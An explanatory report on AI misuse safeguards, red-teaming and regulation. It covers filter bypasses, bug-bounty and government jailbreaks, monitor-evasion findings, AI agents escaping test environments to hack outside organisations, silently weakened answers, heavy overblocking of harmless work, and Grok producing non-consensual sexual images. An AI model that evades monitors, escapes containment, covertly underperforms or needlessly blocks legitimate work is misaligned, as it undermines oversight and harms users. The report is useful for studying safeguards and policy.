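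Anthropic reported at launch that more than 95% of sessions involved no fallback. This figure is not comparable with the 0.05% from the research paper, because one session can contain many requests and the new filters cover more subjects. The rate also varies widely between users, so a virologist might see a fallback in nearly every session while an accountant might never see one.

Fallback protects against misuse only if the second model is much less dangerous. In one Anthropic test of whether models could turn known flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks, Mythos 5 succeeded in 88.4% of trials and Opus 4.8 in 8.8%. However, Opus 4.8 is easier to misuse. An automated attacker got it to complete 57% of a set of mostly simple hacking tasks, compared with 5% for Fable 5. A hacker whom Fable 5 blocks therefore gets a more compliant but much less capable assistant.

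Anthropic's concern about biology rests partly on an exercise in which six teams, each pairing a biologist with an expert in language models, had to protect a crop from an engineered fungus. Two of the three teams with general microbiologists did better than all three teams with plant-disease specialists. Six teams are too few for a firm conclusion, but the result suggests that the model can replace some of the rare expertise needed to develop new biological weapons. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 fell short of the company's threshold for such weapons, but called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment" than for earlier models.

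### Attempts to break the safeguards

Anthropic's system card reports several tests of the cybersecurity safeguards:

| Tester | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Public bug bounty | About 100,000 attempts over roughly 1,000 hours | No universal jailbreak; two that each worked on one task |
| Private bug bounty | 2,000 submissions | No successful jailbreak |
| 10a Labs, a security firm | About 20 hours on one task | No successful jailbreak |
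| Trajectory Labs, a testing company | Five days to adapt its main attack to the launch version | One working attack on Firefox and several simpler tasks; no universal jailbreak |
| UK AI Security Institute | A few hours, then about two more days | Answers to single hacking questions, then some steps of longer tasks |

Participants in the public bounty attacked Opus 4.8 behind similar safeguards, rather than Fable itself. They could not heavily automate their attacks or go back a step after being blocked, both of which a real attacker might do.

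The British government's AI Security Institute made the most worrying progress, because it developed a jailbreak for single questions within hours. It could not reliably get the model to complete long hacking tasks, which matter more for a real attack. The institute called these results interim and warned that the time it took did not measure the safeguards' strength.

Another outside partner found that Fable complied with none of its harmful single-question requests, even when the partner used 30 publicly known jailbreaks. The AI Security Institute's quick success suggests that resistance to known jailbreaks is a poor guide to resistance to new ones. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* also found that vulnerabilities remained in the best-protected models, although some kinds of request required longer and more sophisticated attacks.

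Three days after the launch, the US government restricted foreign access to both models. It had learned that researchers at Amazon had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got the model to identify software flaws and, in one case, produce code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic could not immediately and reliably check users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the order on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day, with additional limitations according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*.

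According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), a new classifier blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. The company had found that several weaker models could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration code. On that evidence, the classifier inconvenienced programmers to block help that attackers could easily get elsewhere, although it did allow the model to return to the market.

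Anthropic attributed the false positives to a safety margin. It deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones get through, and it made the margin larger for Fable than for any earlier model. The margin also gives some protection against jailbreaks, because a weak jailbreak may unlock only harmless requests.

After the relaunch, Anthropic published the categories its cybersecurity classifiers are supposed to distinguish. The classifiers should block plainly criminal work such as ransomware, and also penetration testing, in which security professionals attack a client's systems with permission. They should allow debugging and fixing known flaws. Scanning publicly accessible systems falls in between, and the safety margin catches a large share of it.

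The company also drafted a 0-to-4 scale for jailbreak severity. A jailbreak scores higher the more it adds to attackers' existing tools, the more tasks it works on, and the easier it is to find and use. One that adds nothing to existing tools scores 0 regardless of the other factors. The Amazon technique, as Anthropic describes it, would score at or near 0, yet it led the government to restrict the model. A shared scale would be useful in the next such case, though a company that scores jailbreaks of its own product has an interest in low scores.

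### Limits that users could not see

Anthropic disclosed the restrictions on AI development, but at first it did not tell users when they were applied. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the original system card, which said that the safeguards would make Fable's answers to requests about building advanced language models less effective, rather than having it refuse or fall back to another model. They would do this without notifying the user, for example by modifying the prompt or steering the model's internal activations. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

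Willison, a software developer and blogger, objected to a model that silently corrupts its replies to slow research that might conflict with its maker's goals. Hidden limits also create a particular problem for the people they catch by mistake. An engineer who gets a deliberately weakened answer may abandon a sound design without learning why it seemed to fail. A visible fallback notice would let the engineer rephrase the question, complain or use another company's model.

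When Anthropic reversed the policy two days after the launch, it explained why it had hidden the safeguard. In a statement quoted in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026), the company said that users can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be made robust, which takes time. It said a hidden one could be narrower and cause very few false positives. The 2025 trial partly supports this argument, since immediate feedback helped the attackers. But secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking whether false positives are rare. Anthropic apologised for "the wrong tradeoff" and made flagged requests fall back visibly to Opus 4.8.

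The reversal left open whether Anthropic should restrict this work at all. The company is concerned about speeding up other developers who may build equally risky systems without comparable safeguards. The restriction also hinders its competitors, and Anthropic's terms of service already barred them from using Claude to develop competing models. Willison welcomed the new visibility but wanted Anthropic to drop the whole category.

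### What an 85% drop in biology fallbacks shows

In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called Fable's new safeguards "the elephant in the room" and discussed them before the rest of the system card. The biology filter was especially broad and blocked almost all biology queries at launch. Anthropic had never claimed that it was precise, and released Fable with it because the alternative was to delay the model for everyone by weeks or months.

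On 7 August Anthropic loosened the filter. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that developers rewrote the constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, consulted experts inside and outside the company, and retrained the classifier on new examples. In the company's tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85%. Fable could now interpret blood test results, explain symptoms and help with more clinical work. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still fell back to another model, which by then was Claude Opus 5.

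The 85% drop means that far fewer people were running into the filter, but it is almost no evidence about how many harmful requests get through. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the old filter sent 10,000 biology requests a week to the weaker model, 20 of them harmful, and the new filter sends 1,500, which is 85% fewer. If those 1,500 include all 20 harmful requests, the rewrite was a clear success, but if they include only 10, the new filter misses half of the harmful requests the old one caught.

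Anthropic says it verified that the new classifier still generally triggers on harmful research and on dual-use research, which can serve both good and harmful purposes, but it did not publish a miss rate. To show that safety had not suffered, it would have to run the old and new classifiers on the same set of harmful requests, including jailbreaks, and report how many each one missed. A single rate would tell attackers very little about how to get past the filter, and Anthropic published such a rate, 4.4%, in 2025.

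The size of the drop also depends on how broad the first filter was. A filter that blocks nearly every mention of a cell can be narrowed a lot without any loss of protection. Anthropic may well have reduced false positives without missing more harmful requests, since it retrained the classifier instead of just raising the score at which it blocks, but outsiders can't confirm this from the figure it published.

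### From Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2

Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on 1 September. It designed Fable 5.1's cybersecurity safeguards to block the same risky dual-use exchanges as before, but allowed the model to look for vulnerabilities in source code.

A benchmark comparison published with the release showed more clearly how the safeguards affected programmers. The two models have identical weights, yet Fable scored 5.1 points lower on Terminal-Bench, a test of practical computer tasks. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026), a developer's blog post, attributes the gap to cybersecurity safeguards that interrupted tasks unrelated to hacking. The post also notes that in Anthropic's own attack tests, every successful break ran on the fallback model. The fallback can therefore be the weakest part of the system, although an attacker who reaches it does not get Fable's full abilities.

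Outside scrutiny of the unrestricted model narrowed. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reported that the UK institute did not get Mythos 5.1 before its release, so the institute can find problems only after the company has put the safeguards into use. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes earlier cooperation in which government testers found a universal jailbreak, which the company then used to improve its defences.

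Fable 5.2 followed on 9 November. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the same arrangement as before, in which both versions share one underlying model and the public one has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards. Organisations doing beneficial work in either field can apply for Mythos through verification programmes that Anthropic had recently expanded.

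In the system card for the new version, Anthropic also again discusses the risk that AI could dramatically speed up research, including AI research. This risk is closely related to the reason for limiting help with AI development. In June, Anthropic had concluded that Mythos 5 was not close to replacing the company's researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, headed his discussion of the latest assessment "We Are Being Gaslit Here". If he is right that the company understates this risk, the case for limiting such help is stronger than its assessment implies.

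### Whether the caution is worth its cost

Anthropic's best argument for broad biology filters is that harmless and harmful research often look the same. Scientists grow dangerous pathogens to make live vaccines, and they developed the blood-pressure drug captopril after isolating toxic components of snake venom. A classifier that processes only the conversation can't reliably determine who is asking or what they will do with the answer. The company also cites US intelligence assessments that several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes.

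A rough calculation shows why Anthropic accepts so many false positives. Suppose the filter takes ten hours a year from each of 100,000 biologists, and their time is worth $50 an hour. The annual cost is $50 million. If a biological attack would cause $1 trillion in damage, the filter pays for itself by reducing the yearly probability of an attack by one in 20,000. These numbers are invented, and nobody could measure such a small reduction. The calculation also leaves out treatments that reach patients later because researchers had to use a weaker model. That delay could be the filter's greatest harm, and Anthropic expects that AI can do the most good in biology and medicine.

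The argument works only if Fable gives attackers help they could not get elsewhere. Anthropic's tests suggest this is true of some advanced biology. It was not true of the software flaws in the Amazon report, so the extra false positives there are much harder to justify. Fortune's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (2026) reported that users had complained about excessive blocking even before Fable, and that Anthropic expected to block some harmless requests at first. Excessive blocking is easier to defend if it is temporary, provided Anthropic keeps measuring both false positives and missed misuse as it loosens the filters.

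Verification lets the company check a researcher's employer and purpose before removing a restriction, which gives it information a classifier lacks. A university laboratory working on vaccines can apply through the Life Sciences Verification Program, which offers more permissive safeguards for biology. Independent researchers and students may find it harder to prove who they are and why they need access. Location can matter as much as credentials. According to eWeek, only selected US organisations could use Mythos 5.1 at release, so a vaccine researcher in Nairobi would have had to use the fallback.

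## The EU code for the most capable models and how safeguards are proved

Anthropic chose its own tests for the filters on Claude Fable 5 and decided which results to publish. In the EU, it must also explain to a regulator why the risks of its most capable models are acceptable with those filters in place. Every company that offers such a model in the EU has the same duty, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine companies that don't comply.

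### Article 55 and the code of practice

The AI Act treats general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks, separately from high-risk systems such as the CV screener. Its strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk", the risk that the most advanced capabilities could cause harm across the EU. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ calculations.

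Article 55 requires the provider of such a model to evaluate it, partly through red-teaming, in which people or programs try to make its guardrails fail. The provider must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft and other attacks. The article does not mention filters. The details are in a code of practice that independent experts drafted and the Commission published on 10 July 2025. Only one of its three chapters, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, concerns Article 55.

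The experts who led the drafting assumed the chapter would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies. They warned that the 10²⁵ threshold might cover hundreds of models within a few years, many of them far from the most advanced, and urged the Commission to update it.

Signing the code is voluntary. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists 21 companies that have signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list. A company that does not sign has the same legal duties for any covered model it offers in the EU, but must show in another way that it meets them.

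According to the Commission, signatories get a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty. The Act also requires the Commission to take a company's commitments under the code into account when setting a fine. The code gives weaker protection than a harmonised standard would, because following the code does not create a legal presumption that the company complies.

### What signatories commit to

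For each covered model, a signatory must consider at least four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; large-scale cyberattacks; manipulation of large numbers of people or of important decision-makers; and loss of human control over the model. The signatory then defines measurable risk tiers, based mainly on what the model can do. For example, a biology tier might begin when a model can guide someone with an ordinary science degree through work that normally requires a specialist. At least one tier must be higher than the one the model has reached.

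The company describes which safeguards each tier requires and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. If it isn't, the company may not go ahead with the model until it has reduced the risk and repeated the assessment.

This decision must include a safety margin "appropriate for the systemic risk". The margin must allow for improvements in the model after testing, for tests that failed to reveal its full abilities, and for safeguards "being circumvented, deactivated, or subverted". A company might, for example, introduce the next tier's safeguards before its model reaches that tier. The code does not set a size for the margin. Anthropic also uses the term "safety margin" for the harmless requests that Fable's filters deliberately block. Blocking those requests could contribute to the code's margin, but that margin applies to the judgement about the whole risk.

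The code requires safeguards to be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure (e.g. fine-tuning attacks or jailbreaking)". Fine-tuning means training a finished model further, which can remove its refusals. The code's eight examples of safeguards include "monitoring and filtering the model's inputs and/or outputs", refusal training, and limiting access to vetted users. A company could therefore comply without a filter if its other safeguards were good enough.

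The code sets no minimum catch rate or maximum for false positives, though its preamble encourages methods that reduce biological risks without unduly weakening useful biomedical abilities. It describes the outside criminals who might steal a model as comparable to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million, but for jailbreaks, each company has to work out how skilled the likely attackers are.

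The company explains its decision in a Model Report, which normally has to reach the AI Office, the Commission department that enforces these rules, by the time the model goes on the market. The company must justify in detail why the risks are acceptable and describe the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail. The report must describe every safeguard and its limitations, and compare the risk when safeguards are in place with the risk when testers draw out the model's full abilities. It must also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so that officials can judge the results themselves.

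Signatories generally must update the reports for their most capable models every six months. If a company deliberately changes a model in a way that materially undermines the original justification, it must update the report before the change reaches customers. Anthropic's loosening of Fable's biology filter might have been such a change, depending on how much harmful content the new filter misses. Anthropic did not publish that figure, but the AI Office can ask for it. The public gets only a summary of the report, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

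### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission's powers over these models took effect on 2 August 2026. It can request documents, obtain access to a model for evaluation and order a company to reduce risks. According to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), it can also impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes technical discussions with companies as the "first tool of choice" and the formal powers as being for cases where these are not enough.

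The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. More than 30 companies received them, according to Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026). Mätzler explains in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions about Article 55.

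By then the Commission had a specific reason to ask, because during the summer AI agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing had broken out of their test environments and hacked outside organisations. OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and Anthropic's attacked three other organisations. Both companies told the Commission before the incidents became public, according to Euronext's *EU talks OpenAI Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. On 11 September a Commission spokesman said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (quoted in Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

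The two companies also handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said the requests addressed security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. In November the Commission asked how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

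*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that, as of 6 December 2026, the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or in January. The article relies on a Bloomberg report based on unnamed sources. The Commission confirmed only that it had requested information and was assessing the replies.

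Lawyers doubt that the Act covers the incidents, because it exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. Bloomberg's sources said the escapes could still count as a failure of risk assessment. The code partly supports this view, since signatories commit to assessing risks over a model's whole life, including development. But a voluntary code can't extend the law, and the Commission can fine a company only for breaching the Act. A company would find it harder to claim the exemption if the model was already on sale when it escaped.

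The AI Office also has limited staff for this work. Virkkunen told the European Parliament that the office employed more than 140 people, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. The experts who led the drafting of the chapter had recommended 100 staff for that unit alone. An open letter summarised by Uuk objects that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves, and calls on the EU to build the capacity to check their claims.

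### What a clean test result proves

If a Model Report describes 2,000 failed attempts to break a filter, a statistician can calculate how high the filter's failure rate might still be. Anthropic reported such a series of failed attempts from its private bug bounty for Fable 5.

If every attempt has the same probability *p* of succeeding, and the attempts are independent, the chance that all *n* of them fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

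(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 20, which is 2.996. After 2,000 attempts without a failure, testers can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.15%. To show with the same confidence that a filter fails less than once in a million attempts, they would need about 3 million attempts without a failure.

Even a failure rate of 0.15% would give someone who makes 1,000 independent attempts a 78% chance of at least one success.

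The bound also assumes that the testers' attempts are a random sample of the attempts real attackers will make, which is rarely true. Suppose a filter always fails on one unusual style of request, and testers use that style on average once in 10,000 attempts. The failure rate in random testing is 0.01%, and a series of 2,000 attempts has an 82% chance of missing the weakness. But an attacker who discovers the style will use it every time and face a filter that fails 100% of the time. If the attacker posts it online, others can do the same.

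*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) shows how large this effect can be. The researchers examined 12 published defences against jailbreaks and hidden instructions, most of which had attack success rates close to zero in their original evaluations. When they tailored their attacks to each defence, they got past most of the defences more than 90% of the time.

Another problem is that bug bounty submissions may not be independent. If 40 participants try variations of the same idea, they learn little more than one of them would have alone, so 2,000 submissions may provide only as much evidence as a few hundred independent attempts.

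The calculation is much more reliable for false positives, because ordinary users do not search for harmless wording that a filter will block. If a company draws 3,000 harmless conversations at random from its real traffic and the filter blocks none of them, it can fairly claim a false positive rate below about 0.1% for that traffic. The code does not require companies to measure this rate.

### How outsiders test safeguards

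Because success rates depend heavily on who is attacking, testers also measure how much effort a successful attack takes. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) compares two models released six months apart. The institute's experts needed about 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in the first model and more than 7 hours in the second, roughly a 40-fold increase. The comparison covers only two models and one organisation's testers, and the second jailbreak still took an expert only about a working day.

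The institute also published a procedure for such tests in *Principles for Evaluating Misuse Safeguards of Frontier AI Systems* (2025). The developer first states what its safeguards have to achieve and against which attackers. It then describes the safeguards, collects evidence that they are sufficient, plans how it will reassess them after release, and explains why the evidence and the plan are enough. Setting the requirement first matters because a developer that has already seen the results can choose a requirement its safeguards meet.

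Outside testing of this kind is voluntary in Britain, but the EU code makes it part of the normal process. Signatories must have independent evaluators test a new model unless it is about as safe as one that has already been through the process, or they searched early and found nobody qualified. The code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations. After release, signatories must normally give outside evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards, which evaluators need to find out how much harm the safeguards prevent. Signatories usually may not delay publication of the evaluators' findings for more than 30 business days.

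In late 2026 two developers gave independent evaluators more access. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had given six staff of METR, a non-profit evaluator, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto their reports. OpenAI reported in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) that it had made agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These organisations publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

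Inside access can reveal gaps that attacks on the finished product would miss. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026) describes how two researchers tested, for three weeks, the system that OpenAI used to monitor its own AI agents. They found several ways an agent could avoid monitoring. They also found that the system did not cover reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns by trial and error, when the test began. Customers can't observe those runs, so no bug bounty would have found the gap. OpenAI has since extended monitoring to all such runs for its most capable models.

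These arrangements still depend on the companies' consent. The European Commission's *Call for participants*, published on 27 November for a workshop in January 2027, lists questions that the AI Office has yet to settle, including which internal records evaluators should have access to, on what grounds a company may redact a report, and who would judge the evaluators. The answers matter because an evaluator that a company can replace has a reason to avoid harsh conclusions.

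### From test results to a safety case

Safeguards that take an expert seven hours to bypass may be enough to stop a bored teenager but offer almost no protection against a state weapons programme. A safety case, also used for driverless cars, is a structured argument that connects the test result to the harm the safeguards are supposed to prevent. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) proposes measuring how much effort red-teamers need to get past the safeguards, then using the result to model how many real attackers would be willing to make that effort.

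A simplified example with invented numbers shows how the argument works. Suppose 200 people a year would try to use a model to prepare a biological attack. Each has a 0.01% chance of success without the model and a 0.05% chance with its full help. An unguarded model would then add 0.08 expected successful attacks a year, or one about every 12 years. If red-teaming suggests that only 10 of the 200 have the skill and patience to get past the safeguards, the figure falls to 0.004 a year, or one every 250 years, which is below the company's limit of 0.005.

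Now suppose someone posts a working jailbreak online and 160 of the 200 people can use it. While it works, the model adds attacks at a rate of 0.064 a year. The company would exceed its annual limit if the jailbreak worked for more than about six days. The company can therefore use the safety case to set a deadline for repairs, which it could not do with a jailbreak success rate alone.

The calculation can make guesses look like measurements, because all its inputs are uncertain and the number of would-be attackers could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. But a company that releases a model is relying on guesses about attackers anyway, and writing them down lets a regulator challenge each one. An official might, for instance, accept the red-teaming result but reject the assumption that 190 people would give up.

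The Model Report required by the code is very close to a safety case, because it must include the justification and the conditions under which it would fail. In the example, one such condition would be a public jailbreak that the company can't fix within six days. As with driverless cars, the company writes the argument for its own product.

### Models that anyone can download

These arguments assume that the provider runs the model on its own servers. If it publishes the weights, anyone can download and run the model. The weights do not include the provider's input and output filters, which are separate programs, or its account checks, logs or repairs. A provider can publish a filter alongside the model, as Meta has done with Llama Guard, but a person who wants help with a weapon will not switch it on. Refusal training does come with the weights, but fine-tuning can remove it.

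Researchers have therefore tried to build safeguards that survive fine-tuning. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa and colleagues (2024) simulated fine-tuning attacks during training and adjusted the model so that the attacks stopped working. They reported that the safeguards withstood hundreds of steps of fine-tuning. Qi and colleagues (2024) re-examined this method and another in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, and found that small changes to the attack could defeat them.

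Removing dangerous material before training has worked better so far. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues filtered text related to biological threats out of the training data, then trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. These models had much less knowledge of the subject than unfiltered models but did about as well on unrelated tasks. They resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of biothreat text, more than ten times as much as earlier methods could withstand.

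A serious group could still easily afford that attack. By the usual estimate of six calculations per weight per token, it needs about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ calculations, which a single high-end graphics processor could complete in roughly nine hours. Finding more text of that kind would probably be harder than paying for the computing. The researchers also found that a filtered model could use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, so filtering the training data protects less if the model can search the web. Filtering may also be less suitable for cybersecurity, because attacking software takes much the same knowledge as writing it well.

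The code does not exempt open models with systemic risk. A signatory's safeguards have to be adequate for the way it releases the model, and the chapter's list of risk sources includes "vulnerability to adversarial removal of guardrails". A company that publishes weights therefore can't rely on a filter that users can leave out. It has to show that the risk is acceptable even after someone has fine-tuned the model to stop refusing. One of the code's suggested safeguards is to keep the weights private at first and widen access gradually.

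Some of the code's duties are lighter for open models. The rules on protecting a model's weights from theft stop applying once the weights are public, because anyone can download them. A closed model is also exempt if a more capable model is already available for download.

The greatest difficulty with open-weight models comes after release, because the Commission can order a company to withdraw a model but the company can't retrieve copies that people have already downloaded. A company deciding whether to publish weights therefore has to allow for attacks that nobody has invented yet, while the provider of a closed model can respond to attacks as they appear. But open weights also let independent researchers examine a model without the developer's permission, and let hospitals run one without sending patients' data to another company.

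Open models also limit how long a closed model's filters stay useful. The AI Security Institute's trends report, citing outside estimates, put open models four to eight months behind the best closed ones. If that gap holds, a dangerous ability that a company filters today could be available without a filter within a year, unless the developers of open models remove it.

### California, New York and the Federal Trade Commission

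American state laws require companies to publish their safety plans and follow them, but let the companies decide how much risk is acceptable. California's SB 53, which has applied since 1 January 2026, covers developers that use more than 10²⁶ calculations to train a model. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework that explains how they assess catastrophic risks, which safeguards they apply and how they use outside evaluators. A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

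New York's RAISE Act was originally much closer to the EU approach. The version legislators passed in June 2025 would have prohibited a large developer from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing on changes that removed the prohibition and brought the act into line with California's law. The amended act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

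| | EU Article 55 and the code | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duty | Keep systemic risks acceptable and justify this to the AI Office | Publish a safety framework and follow it | Publish a safety framework and follow it |
| Who decides whether safeguards are good enough | The company first, then the Commission | The company | The company |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
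| Maximum penalty | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Status in December 2026 | Enforceable since August | In force since January | Due to apply from January 2027 |

Suppose a company's published framework commits it to spending one day a year testing its biology filter, and it does so. It would probably comply with California's law as long as the framework covered the required subjects and the company described it honestly. In the EU, the Commission could find the testing inadequate and order the company to do more. For a company with $20 billion in annual turnover, a 3% fine in the EU would be $600 million, while a violation in California costs at most $1 million.

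Publication alone puts some pressure on companies, because outsiders can compare a company's framework with those of its competitors and with its later conduct, whereas most of what the AI Office receives stays confidential. State officials can also notice that a company skipped a test it had promised, even if they don't understand the filter as well as its developer does. But the laws give a cautious company a reason to write vague commitments, because precise ones are easier to break.

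The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, is relying on an older law against unfair or deceptive business practices. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had sent subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI as part of an investigation begun that summer. The agency reportedly sought documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). Anthropic said the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to the design of its models. A subpoena is only a demand for evidence, and the agency has not publicly accused either company of breaking the law.

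The law on deception can penalise a company that misleads customers about how well its filter works, but it doesn't require the filter to catch any particular share of harmful requests. If a company advertised that its safeguards blocked 99% of attacks, but its own red team had got past them half the time, the FTC could use the red team's results as evidence. An unfairness claim could cover more, because it doesn't require a false statement. The FTC would have to show that the practice caused or was likely to cause substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid, and that its benefits did not outweigh that injury. This would be difficult for a jailbreak that harmed nobody, and the organisations that the escaped agents hacked were not necessarily customers of either company.

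## Grok and the EU ban on systems that make sexual images without consent

Sexual images of real people made without their consent are common, and since 2 December 2026 the EU's AI Act has banned the systems that make them. The ban can also apply to an ordinary image generator whose guardrails are too weak. Lawmakers added the ban after Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, had publicly produced sexualised images of real people for weeks.

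### Grok's image editor

In late December 2025, X, the social network then owned by xAI, let users change any picture on the site by sending Grok an instruction. They did not need consent from the person who had posted the picture or the person in it. Within days, users were asking Grok to put women in bikinis or take off their clothes, and Grok was posting the results publicly. According to Privacy International's *Collateral Damage*, the people depicted included celebrities, politicians and reportedly minors, and users needed only ordinary photos posted online.

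The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, classified a random sample of 20,000 images from the roughly 4.6 million that Grok produced over 11 days. From this sample, it estimated that Grok had produced about 3 million sexualised images, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The New York Times published a lower estimate of at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days. The centre counted images of people in swimwear and underwear as sexualised, as well as nudity. It did not establish how many images began as photographs of real people, so its estimate is not a count of victims.

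X first responded on 9 January 2026 by limiting image requests in public posts to paying subscribers. Subscribers could still make these requests, and the limit did not apply to the separate Grok app. On 14 January X announced that it had stopped Grok's account on the site from editing photographs of real people to show them in revealing clothing, even for subscribers.

Reuters then tested the restrictions. Its reporters submitted clothed photographs of themselves and one another and asked for sexualised versions, often telling Grok that the person had not agreed. Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests in mid-January and 29 of 43 later that month. These samples are small, but the guardrail was not working if it still failed about two thirds of the time in the later test. Rival chatbots from OpenAI, Google and Meta refused similar requests, so better protection was possible. *EU Lawmakers Move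 to Ban AI Nudifiers, but Enforcement Remains Unclear* (Soares, 2026) reported in June that Grok still generated sexualised deepfakes of famous women.

Several regulators opened investigations under existing laws. The British communications regulator Ofcom opened its investigation on 12 January, under a law that allows fines of up to 10% of worldwide revenue. On 26 January the European Commission opened proceedings under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, to examine whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok's functions. In February the British and Irish data protection authorities opened inquiries into the use of personal data. These laws covered how a platform manages risks, illegal content and personal data, but none prohibited a company from selling a tool that undresses people in images.

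### Which images and systems the ban covers

The Commission proposed amendments to the AI Act in November 2025, mainly to simplify it and delay the high-risk rules. Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, added the ban during the negotiations. Parliament approved the package in June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to European Parliament Research.

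Article 5 of the Act lists prohibited practices, and the amendment adds two. Point (ba) covers AI systems that generate or manipulate realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activities, without their explicit consent. Point (bb) covers child sexual abuse material, regardless of consent.

The ban on child abuse material has an exception for conduct that national law permits under a "without right" defence. *The 2026 revision of the AI Act* (Radel-Cormann, 2026) gives medical and scientific purposes as examples, and recital 13 adds police work and red-teaming. Testers need the exception because checking whether a filter stops such material may produce some, which is otherwise a serious crime. But the exception depends on each country's law, so a test that is legal in one member state could be a crime in another.

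Recital 12 defines the limits of the ban for images of adults. Intimate parts include the genitals, exposed buttocks and exposed female breasts. A depiction is realistic if the person's face, voice or body is credible, even if the setting is absurd, so a lifelike nude of a minister on the moon would count but a cartoon of the same scene would not. The ban does not cover nude images of people who do not exist, or virtual fitting rooms that leave intimate parts covered. Paragraph 1b also excludes edits to an existing intimate picture, such as a new background, if they neither expose more of the person nor change the sexual activity shown.

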